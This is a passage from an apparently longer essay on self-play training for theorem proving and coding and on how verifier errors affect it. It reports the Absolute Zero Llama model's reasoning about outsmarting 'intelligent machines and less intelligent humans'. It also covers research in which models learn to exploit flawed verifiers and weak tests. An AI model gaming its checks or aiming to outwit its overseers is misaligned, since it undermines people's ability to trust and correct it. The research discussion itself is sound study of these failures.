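Their own system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), works in full Lean and starts from a model that can already write proofs. One language model plays both roles. As conjecturer, it receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in an existing dataset. The prover then trains on proofs that Lean accepts, except those of statements it already proves at least half the time. The conjecturer trains on its own earlier conjectures if they meet three conditions:

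- The prover succeeded at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, which means between 1 and 8 times out of 32.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received, so the new statement is related to the old one.
- The proof is not unusually short for the length of the statement. This removes the worst fifth of the remaining conjectures, on the theory that a long statement with a short proof is probably just cluttered.

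One starting theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer used it to produce a harder statement, that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every positive whole number n, which can be proved with a similar technique. Another conjecture was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true but oddly weak, because the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think it may still help the prover connect algebra with number theory, though they doubt anyone would have put it in a dataset.

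Conjectures like these gave the prover much more to learn from. In a version of the experiment in Isabelle, another proof assistant, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, while the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures. In Lean, STP eventually proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the statements that were still unproved and judged 13 to be unprovable, often because they lacked an assumption. If that sample is representative, STP had proved slightly more than half of the provable statements.

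The training also helped with other problems. Including proofs of the conjectures in the final training stage raised scores on two separate benchmarks by 2 to 3 percentage points, a useful gain but a small one for 3.6 million generated conjectures.

STP still depends on human problems, because LeanWorkbook consists of translated human problems and the conjecturer starts from theorems in the dataset. When selecting conjectures for training, the system gives more weight to those that resemble the dataset's unproved statements. Dong and Ma added this weighting because the conjecturer might otherwise settle on a single topic. They wanted a system that could improve indefinitely without more data, but it still relies on the human problems to keep its conjectures varied and relevant.

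### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove the problem set altogether for coding. One language model proposes tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both. Every task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is 12. There are three types of task:

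- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output. The answer is 12.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The solver could answer [1, 2, 3], but [6] is also correct, because the interpreter only checks that the program returns 12.
- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.

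For the first two types, the model proposes a program and an input, and the interpreter supplies the output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. For induction, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, s, over several attempts:

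r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, s is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. One success in eight would earn 0.875, and seven would earn 0.125. If the solver fails every time or succeeds every time, the proposer gets nothing. (Badly formatted or invalid responses lose points.)

Proposers usually get no reward for almost impossible tasks, because every attempt fails. If a task's true pass rate is p, the expected reward with eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%, and is only 0.07 when p is 1%. The formula therefore favors tasks that are hard but within reach, much like STP's limit of a quarter.

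Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and math benchmarks. The table gives the average of the coding and math scores, and the gain in each subject in percentage points:

| Starting model | Before | After | Coding gain | Math gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
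| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The three Qwen models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, with larger models improving more. But the 14-billion-parameter model started with a lower math score than the 7-billion one (20.2 compared with 23.9), which left it more room to improve. The models trained only on tasks about programs, not on math benchmark problems, so some of the math gain may come from better use of what they learned in pretraining.

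Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, but the two had different starting models. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 with self-made tasks, slightly below the 48.6 of the model trained on human-selected problems.

Training the model to pose better tasks also accounted for only about a fifth of the total gain. Qwen2.5-7B started at 39.8 and reached 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver, 1.4 points below the score with both roles trained. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on tasks that the pretrained model could already write when shown varied examples.

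The "zero" in the name refers to the problems and answers used in this stage of training. People still supplied:

- a model pretrained on large amounts of human text and code
- Python and its interpreter
- the three task types
- the prompts, including instructions to make each new task different from the examples
- the reward formulas and the rules for rejecting programs

The researchers also supplied one example program, which returns its input, but they say the loop can start without it. The task types are probably the most important item on the list after the pretrained model, because the proposer can vary the programs endlessly but can't add a fourth task type, even if one would be more useful.

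Yang and colleagues describe such systems as changing who does the recurring work. Their five-level scale runs from people judging every answer to a loop in which the tasks, rewards and model develop together. They stress that the scale doesn't measure how much human knowledge is built into a system, and that even systems at its top level may rely on human objectives, data and tools.

The Llama version produced reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues cite as a reason people still need to oversee these systems.

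### Longer problems and hidden repetition

A reward for difficulty can lead a conjecturer to write problems that are hard for uninteresting reasons. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that Minimo's conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper. For example, a system that has proved 0 + 0 = 0 could then propose (0 + 0) + (0 + 0) = 0 and keep adding brackets. Each statement takes more steps to prove than the last, and a prover may well fail on the long ones, but none requires a new idea. STP's rule against long statements with short proofs removes some of this clutter, but it can't remove all of it because a cluttered statement may also need a long proof.

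Conjectures can also become too similar. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems are varied. Developers can penalize repetition, but the result then depends on how they measure repetition.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) examines this in R-Zero, where a "Challenger" model writes math questions in ordinary language and a "Solver" model answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, and it is reduced for questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch. R-Zero typically improved for about three rounds and then stalled or got worse. The measured repetition fell throughout, even though the questions were becoming more alike.

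Li and colleagues call this "diversity illusion" and give two causes. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compares only wording. For example, one question might give 10 animals with 28 legs and ask how many are chickens and how many are rabbits, while another gives 10 vehicles with 28 wheels and asks how many are motorcycles and how many are cars. They share few words, but both require solving a + b = 10 and 2a + 4b = 28, so the second gives the Solver almost nothing new to learn.

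To detect this, R-Diverse has a code model turn each question into a short program that solves it, with generic names instead of chickens or cars. R-Diverse then compares each program with the others in the batch and with those from earlier rounds. About 30% of the Solver's training data in each round comes from older questions, so that it doesn't forget them.

| Average over seven math benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
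|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse kept improving through the fifth round, which supports the diagnosis. But its lead after three rounds was small, and the Solver trained for only 75 steps over the five rounds, so we don't know whether the improvement would last.

R-Zero has a second weakness that could explain part of the decline. It has no outside verifier and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If the Solver usually makes the same mistake on a question, training reinforces the mistake. R-Diverse keeps this majority vote, so its results show that more varied questions help. They don't show how the same questions would have worked with reliable answers. In STP and Absolute Zero, a conjecturer can propose a dull problem but can't cause a wrong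 answer to be treated as correct.

### When self-play could keep growing

These experiments all ended after a limited number of rounds, so they can't show whether such a system could keep finding new theorems indefinitely. Chen and Li's June 2026 paper gives conditions under which it could.

They represent mathematics as a network in which every point is a theorem. A link joins two theorems if any prover of the type in question would have similar success rates on both. The conjecturer starts at a theorem that the system has already proved and moves to a randomly chosen neighbor. The prover attempts that one, a verifier checks the proof, and the next version of the prover trains on the successes. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems within the prover's reach then grows exponentially, provided that five assumptions hold:

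- The system starts with a collection of theorems whose proofs are known, such as elementary-school problems.
- Training on theorems from a given source makes the prover reliable on most other theorems from that source.
- Every prover of this type has similar success rates on linked theorems.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbors of any theorem.
- The network is infinite and so well connected that every finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside it.

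After t rounds, the number of theorems is at least

C × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

Here C depends on the starting collection, and ε is the share of training theorems on which the prover may still be unreliable. The number κ describes the connections between theorems. If we add up the number of links each theorem in a group has, links that leave the group must make up at least 1/κ of the total.

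Suppose each theorem has four neighbors and the network keeps branching without looping back. At least half of the links from any group then lead outside it, so κ is 2. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed minimum grows by a factor of (0.95 / 0.875)² per round, an increase of about 18%. After 30 rounds, it would be about 140 times its starting value.

Suppose the theorems form a single line, like 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on. The links of 1,000 neighboring theorems add up to 2,000, but only two of those links lead to new theorems. The fifth assumption then fails, so the guarantee no longer holds.

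Nobody has shown that real mathematics is more like the branching network than the line. The third and fifth assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because each new theorem has to be close enough to an old one for the prover to prove it, yet the steps still have to lead somewhere new. The theorem therefore gives sufficient conditions for unlimited growth, but it isn't a prediction that STP would achieve it. The first assumption also requires a stock of solved problems, which in practice usually comes from people.

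Even exponential growth could be worthless, because the theorems might all be closely related, like ever more complex sums, as Chen and Li acknowledge. They propose counting every theorem within a few links of one that the prover can prove. By this measure, a prover with six theorems spread over two separate areas scores higher than one with six theorems in the same area. They also design a conjecturer that favors steps towards such variety. This would reduce repetition, but a theorem in a remote area that nobody cares about still counts as much as one that settles a famous question.

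### Problems that mathematicians care about

The most impressive results of 2026 came from problems that people had posed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years, according to The Washington Post. At the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its Astra model. Each solved or advanced a long-standing open problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, which also reports complaints about the company's academic conduct. Willison (2026) adds that nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade.

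The solutions were cheap. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's estimate of about $2,000 in computing costs at an earlier model's prices. Willison takes this as the cost per problem and points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

The ten problems were important because people had been interested in them for years. Yuen (2026), who had spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of the topics, writes of several of the problems in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, "I feel their importance in my bones". A verifier could confirm the proofs, but only people who knew the field could explain why these ten mattered more than ten random theorems of the same length.

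OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was much larger. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz later wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

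Problem 180 in that release was Barnette's conjecture, that every network of a certain kind has a closed route that visits each point exactly once. Willison (2026) reposted a comment by Jake Boggan, who had worked on the conjecture on and off for 24 years and felt a distant sadness when he learned of the proof. Probably no one would react that way to one of STP's 3.6 million conjectures. The comparison isn't a fair test of STP, which generates problems for practice, but it shows how different practice problems are from problems that people want solved.

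There is much less evidence that models can pose new problems that mathematicians value. The nearest examples are conjectures that help answer a human question. In a physics preprint from February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the key formula for a quantity that physicists wanted to calculate, and another OpenAI model proved the formula. Conjecturing it was a real contribution, and arguably harder than proving a given formula, but people had already chosen the problem.

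AlphaGeometry improved a human problem more mechanically. Its program traced the proof of a 2004 olympiad problem backwards and found that one condition was unnecessary, which gave a more general theorem. A program can search for this kind of improvement because "the same conclusion from fewer assumptions" has an exact meaning.

Importance has no such definition, so a developer who wants to reward it needs a substitute. The developer could reward a conjecture if its proof makes other theorems easier to prove, which a program could measure by running a prover with and without the conjecture. The result would depend on which other theorems were chosen. If the model had invented those too, it could build a large collection of theorems that were useful only to one another. Open problems from human mathematics would make the measure more meaningful, but people would again have decided what the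 model should work towards.

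## The verifiers: who writes them and what their errors do

People also write most verifiers, and a faulty verifier can do more harm than a dull problem, which wastes computing power. A faulty verifier rewards wrong answers, and training can then make those answers more common.

### What people write into a verifier

Lean's verdicts rest on a fairly small amount of human writing. Lean's kernel applies rules of logic that its developers chose, and Mathlib relies on three axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists:

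- `propext`: two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof can take an element from any collection known not to be empty, without a rule for picking it.
- `Quot.sound`: if we decide to treat certain objects as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4, the resulting objects really are equal.

Mathlib's definitions are a much larger body of work. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, thousands of researchers now take part in formalizing mathematics. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told the magazine that a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks to formalize, even when the concepts it needs are already in the computer.

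Other verifiers depend on human choices in different places:

| Verifier | What people usually write | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Rules, axioms and definitions | A definition doesn't match the intended concept |
| Test suite | Inputs and the expected results | No test covers the faulty case, or an expected result is wrong |
| Simulator | Equations, constants and approximations | The real system behaves differently |
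| Answer key | The answers | The answer is wrong, or a correct alternative is missing |

### A proof that nobody can read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little of a formal proof people may need to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Just reading it, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take almost 600 days.

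The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. They did not read the 17 million lines, because a valid Lean proof leaves only a few things to confirm.

A Lean project can compile without errors even though Lean never checked the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, explains that this can happen when the project's main file doesn't import the file with the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled, and a separate rebuild on a machine with no network connection produced the same proof file, byte for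 byte.

Another is that the proof assumes nothing extra. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, including a false one, but it can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. The five main theorems in Alpöge's library depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checking software could also have a bug. As Hindustan Times points out, Lean has had bugs before, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities also checked an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the results.

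Finally, the theorem has to be the Riemann hypothesis and not something else. Lean can't determine this, because it depends on what mathematicians mean by the name. But the text that people have to read is short. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics states the theorem in one line by referring to Mathlib's definition, which reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
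    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that defined the zeta function in Lean and used it to state the Riemann hypothesis. The familiar formula, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, only works when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the interesting zeros lie elsewhere, so Mathlib needs a more complicated definition. Mathlib includes proofs that its function agrees with the familiar formula wherever the formula works, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader can confirm the definition without following every detail. The function's value at 1 is a matter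 of convention, and the statement of the hypothesis excludes that point.

People have got this step wrong. In 2025, someone who had posted a Lean file about the Riemann hypothesis acknowledged on Zulip, the Lean users' chat site, that it was more of a sketch than a finished formalization. A second version was supposed to remove the axioms added in the first and prove the hypothesis instead of only defining it.

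Certifying a proof also doesn't mean that anyone understands it. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet. That matters to mathematicians but doesn't affect a training loop, which uses only the verifier's verdict.

### Is it harmless that people wrote the rules?

Human authorship of the rules arguably matters little, because people choose the rules but not what follows from them. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, Loeffler and Stoll's paper appeared more than a year before the proof, so they could not have known the verdict, and nothing in their definition favored either answer.

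The argument is right about this case, but it has exceptions even in mathematics. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Someone could add it or its negation as an axiom, and a proof checker would then accept whichever answer they chose.

More often, people disagree about whether a formal statement expresses what they wanted to know. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the released Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the related prize problem excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties.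 This is one critic's view, but rechecking the proof in Lean couldn't settle the matter, because Woit objects to what OpenAI says the theorem means.

The argument mostly fails for test suites. The program that made two passes through a list passed all four sorting tests, and that result also "followed from the rules". Nobody chose to accept that program, but the person who wrote the tests made this possible by using only short lists. A simulator with a wrong equation likewise gives wrong results that no one intended. People choose the verdicts in an answer key directly.

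A verifier that doesn't rely on human opinion isn't necessarily accurate. It can apply its rules perfectly, even to candidates its authors never imagined, and still reward the wrong thing because the rules don't match the purpose. The damage depends partly on how often this happens.

### How many errors a filter can tolerate

Feng and colleagues derive an exact threshold for a simple case in which every example has one of two labels, such as "cat" or "dog". A generator labels the examples and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A new model then trains only on the examples the verifier kept.

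Out of all the examples, a fraction (1 − p)φ are correct and kept, and pψ are wrong and kept. Correct labels are in the majority if

(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels:

| Wrong labels kept (ψ) | Threshold p* | Correct share of the kept data | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
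| 0 | 1 | 100% | Succeeds |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 67% | Succeeds |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 50% | Exactly at the threshold |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 43% | Fails |

With unlimited data, the new model's accuracy drops abruptly from 100% below the threshold to 0% above it. It falls to 0% because there are only two labels, so a model trained on mostly wrong ones learns to predict the opposite of the correct label. The theorem assumes a simple linear classifier and a verifier that treats each example independently.

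The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A verifier that keeps 9% of the correct labels and 3% of the wrong ones has the same p* as one that keeps 90% and 30%, although it needs ten times as many candidates to produce the same amount of data. Rejecting more correct labels therefore uses more computing power, but doesn't move the threshold if the share of wrong labels kept falls by the same factor.

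Even a filter that fails the threshold can improve the data. In the last row, the share of correct labels rises from 40% to 43%. The same weak verifier could ruin training if each new model always chooses the majority label, but slowly help if each new model reproduces the mix of labels it was trained on. In the second case, each round would multiply the ratio of correct to wrong labels by φ/ψ, or 1.125, and correct labels would be in the majority after four rounds.

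Feng and colleagues also tested noisy verifiers on their eigenvalue task. The earlier figures for that task, 20.2% for the generator's default answers and 60.4% for the best of 50 candidates, measure the possible gain from selection, not the results of training. For the training experiment, they filtered only the default answers and trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million examples.

Without a filter, the new model was worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data as the generator had trained on. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Other filters kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With these, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a poor verifier that keeps slightly more than half of the wrong answers.

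They consider 0.65 close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but an accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 0.8. The theory may not transfer exactly, because an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways. Different wrong answers push a model towards a single false answer less strongly than wrong labels do when there are only two possible labels.

A stronger model isn't always a better verifier either. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or Llama-3 selected the ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its selections were hardly better than random ones, while Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy for it to learn. The best selector measured overlap with human-written summaries, so its selections depended directly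 on human text.

### Why repeated rounds end at the verifier's belief

Verifier errors can matter more when the loop runs many times. Yi and colleagues study a model that estimates a set of numbers, θ, from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts a data point that is close enough to what θ_c predicts. It returns only yes or no, not θ_c.

For example, suppose the true value of a number is 10, the verifier's reference value is 11, and the first model's estimate is 7. The model generates values scattered around 7. The verifier keeps mostly the higher ones, because they are closer to 11, so the average of the accepted values is above 7. The next model starts from that average. If each round halves the distance to 11 (an invented rate), the estimates are 7, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then rises towards 1.

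A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would think the method worked perfectly. The final error of 1 is still smaller than the original 3, so the loop was worth running. But if the first estimate had been 9.5, the same verifier would have made the estimate worse in the long run.

Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable retraining process, the expected squared distance after k rounds satisfies

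E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. What remains is θ_c, whatever the first model was. A stricter verifier gets there faster but doesn't change the destination. More data doesn't help either, since it only removes the noise around the wrong value.

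In their image experiment, they trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images picked the most realistic 10% of the generated digits. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The generator improved because the loop passed on much of what the verifier had learned from images the generator never saw. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

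When the verifier is a model, this amounts to slowly copying the verifier. The comparison is looser for Lean, which doesn't measure how typical a proof is. Yi and colleagues ask whether the model recovers the process that produced its data, whereas training against a proof checker or a test suite rewards passing. The nearest equivalent of θ_c for a test suite is a model that always passes the tests, whether or not its programs work.

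Making the check stricter doesn't always help, even if the check is perfectly accurate. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, extend this kind of analysis with a verifier that knows the truth and accepts any answer within a chosen tolerance. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, tightening the tolerance can lower the error at first, then raise it because fewer samples remain. When the model's systematic errors are large compared with the random variation in its answers, the verifier also tends to select examples that the model already handles well, so the accepted data contain few corrections. When training updates all the parameters and the tolerance is small enough compared with that random variation, the influence of the original error shrinks geometrically over repeated rounds.

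### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Real verifiers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites err mostly by accepting wrong code. An audit of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks found that 28.5% had a wrong fix that passed the tests. Formal benchmarks also have faults. An audit of five produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, including statements that are trivially true and others that cannot be proved.

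For random errors, the theory is simple. A correct answer gets a reward with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, so the average difference is

J = φ − ψ

GRPO compares each answer with the group average, so a verifier's general tendency to accept too much cancels out, leaving a signal weakened by the factor J. If J is positive, training should still go in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

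Experimental results roughly match the formula. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. With rewards reversed for half of the questions, J is zero and the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for only 30% of the questions, which the formula doesn't predict, so tolerance for noise also depends on the model.

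Errors that a model can learn to cause are far more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted wrong answers that had a particular feature. With a feature the model could easily learn to produce, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. With another feature, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the verifier rewarded the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Similar failures occurred without planted errors. In one study with a language model as judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed.

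These results show that a verifier's measured error rate is a poor guide by itself. The rate also changes during training, because the model's answers change. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### A test suite that rewarded wrong programs without much harm

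A test suite that passes wrong programs would seem to be a serious problem, because it repeats the same mistake every time and the errors never average out. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, setting the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them in advance.

Zhang trained two sets of models with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One set was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters), the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang then used the larger suite to score both sets on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

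The models trained on the better tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74, so the data are compatible with no difference. Zhang had decided beforehand that any difference below 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the whole interval is below that. The result rules out a large average effect in models of this size trained for this long, though a small effect is still possible.

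The weak tests made training look better than it was, raising the average reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A tougher test suite can therefore still be wrong. Counting every disagreement as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the figure.

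The share of rewarded programs that passed only the weak tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Some of these programs may have been correct. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests left existing mistakes in place more than they introduced new ones. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

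There are some signs that the average hides harm. On the 47 test tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, the models trained on better tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the other tasks from the same benchmark. But Zhang found this after looking at the data, five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and the other two models don't clearly show it. A small check before training predicted where the false rewards would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured how many passed only the weak tests. On tasks where at least one did, 45.9% of later rewards went to programs that failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

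### Why the same error rate can have opposite effects

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for why some false positives spread and others don't. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8, with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one, so its error rate was the same in every run. The runs differed only in how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

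| | Wrong share of rewarded answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Each problem accepts a different wrong answer | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All problems accept the same wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The difference arises because all the problems share the same parameters. If the verifier accepts "01" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63, those rejections make "01" less likely on every problem, including the one where it would have earned a reward. If the verifier accepts "01" for all 64, each reward makes it more likely on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

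The 16.0% depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which collapsed and ended at 56%. The median was 11%, below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs. The trend held at every learning rate where training was stable, but whether wrong answers became more or less common than before training depended on the setting.

If this carries over to large models, it would fit the other results well. A weak test for one programming task accepts a mistake that the tests for other tasks would catch, so training is unlikely to reinforce it. A judge that consistently misses one kind of error misses it on every question, so a model can earn rewards everywhere with the same trick. Li and colleagues propose this only as a hypothesis, and a model with about 100,000 parameters isn't strong evidence about one with billions. Still,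 it seems sensible to start by fixing the errors that recur across many problems. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

### When a model writes the verifier

Writing verifiers by hand limits how many kinds of task a loop can use, so developers have started using models to write them. In ReSyn, a project from February 2026, a language model writes the verifiers for reasoning tasks.

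A model can write a verifier for problems it can't solve, because checking is often easier than solving. A model that can't solve a hard sudoku can still write a correct checker, which only needs to confirm that the original digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The checker computes its verdicts from those rules, whether a model or a person wrote it. The model can then learn from puzzles beyond its current ability.

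The kind of check the model writes matters a lot. To write a test with a specific expected result, the model has to work out that result itself, and any mistake becomes part of the verifier. It can write a rule such as "each digit once" without knowing the answer. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. The researchers could detect this because they already had that solution. SWE-Universe likewise relied on human fixes to check the test scripts that its agent wrote.

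Having more models check the verifier may add little. In another study from the survey, nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that their votes gave only about as much information as two independent votes. These models have presumably learned from much of the same human text. If the same model writes the verifier and generates the answers, both may contain the same misreading of the rules, which running the code won't reveal.

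The loop can also run without a separate verifier, as in R-Zero, which used a majority vote. In another run that rewarded the most common answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. But in a different study, adding a check in Lean to the most common answer gave one model an average score of 35.40, almost the same as the 35.56 from training on the true answers. A little outside checking can apparently replace many human answers, at least in mathematics.

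Models are also starting to write the formal mathematics that proof checkers rely on. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. At van Doorn's rate of days or weeks per page, people would have needed decades of combined labor to formalize its roughly 7,654 pages. The agents removed most of that work, but the definitions and theorems came from the human text, which mathematicians had been writing since 2005.

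Machine-written verifiers remove much more human labor than human content. A model that writes a sudoku checker has learned the rules of sudoku from people. It could invent a puzzle with new rules and write an equally reliable checker for it, but its criteria for a worthwhile puzzle would still come largely from human writing.

The August 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues measures the labor. Its five levels are:

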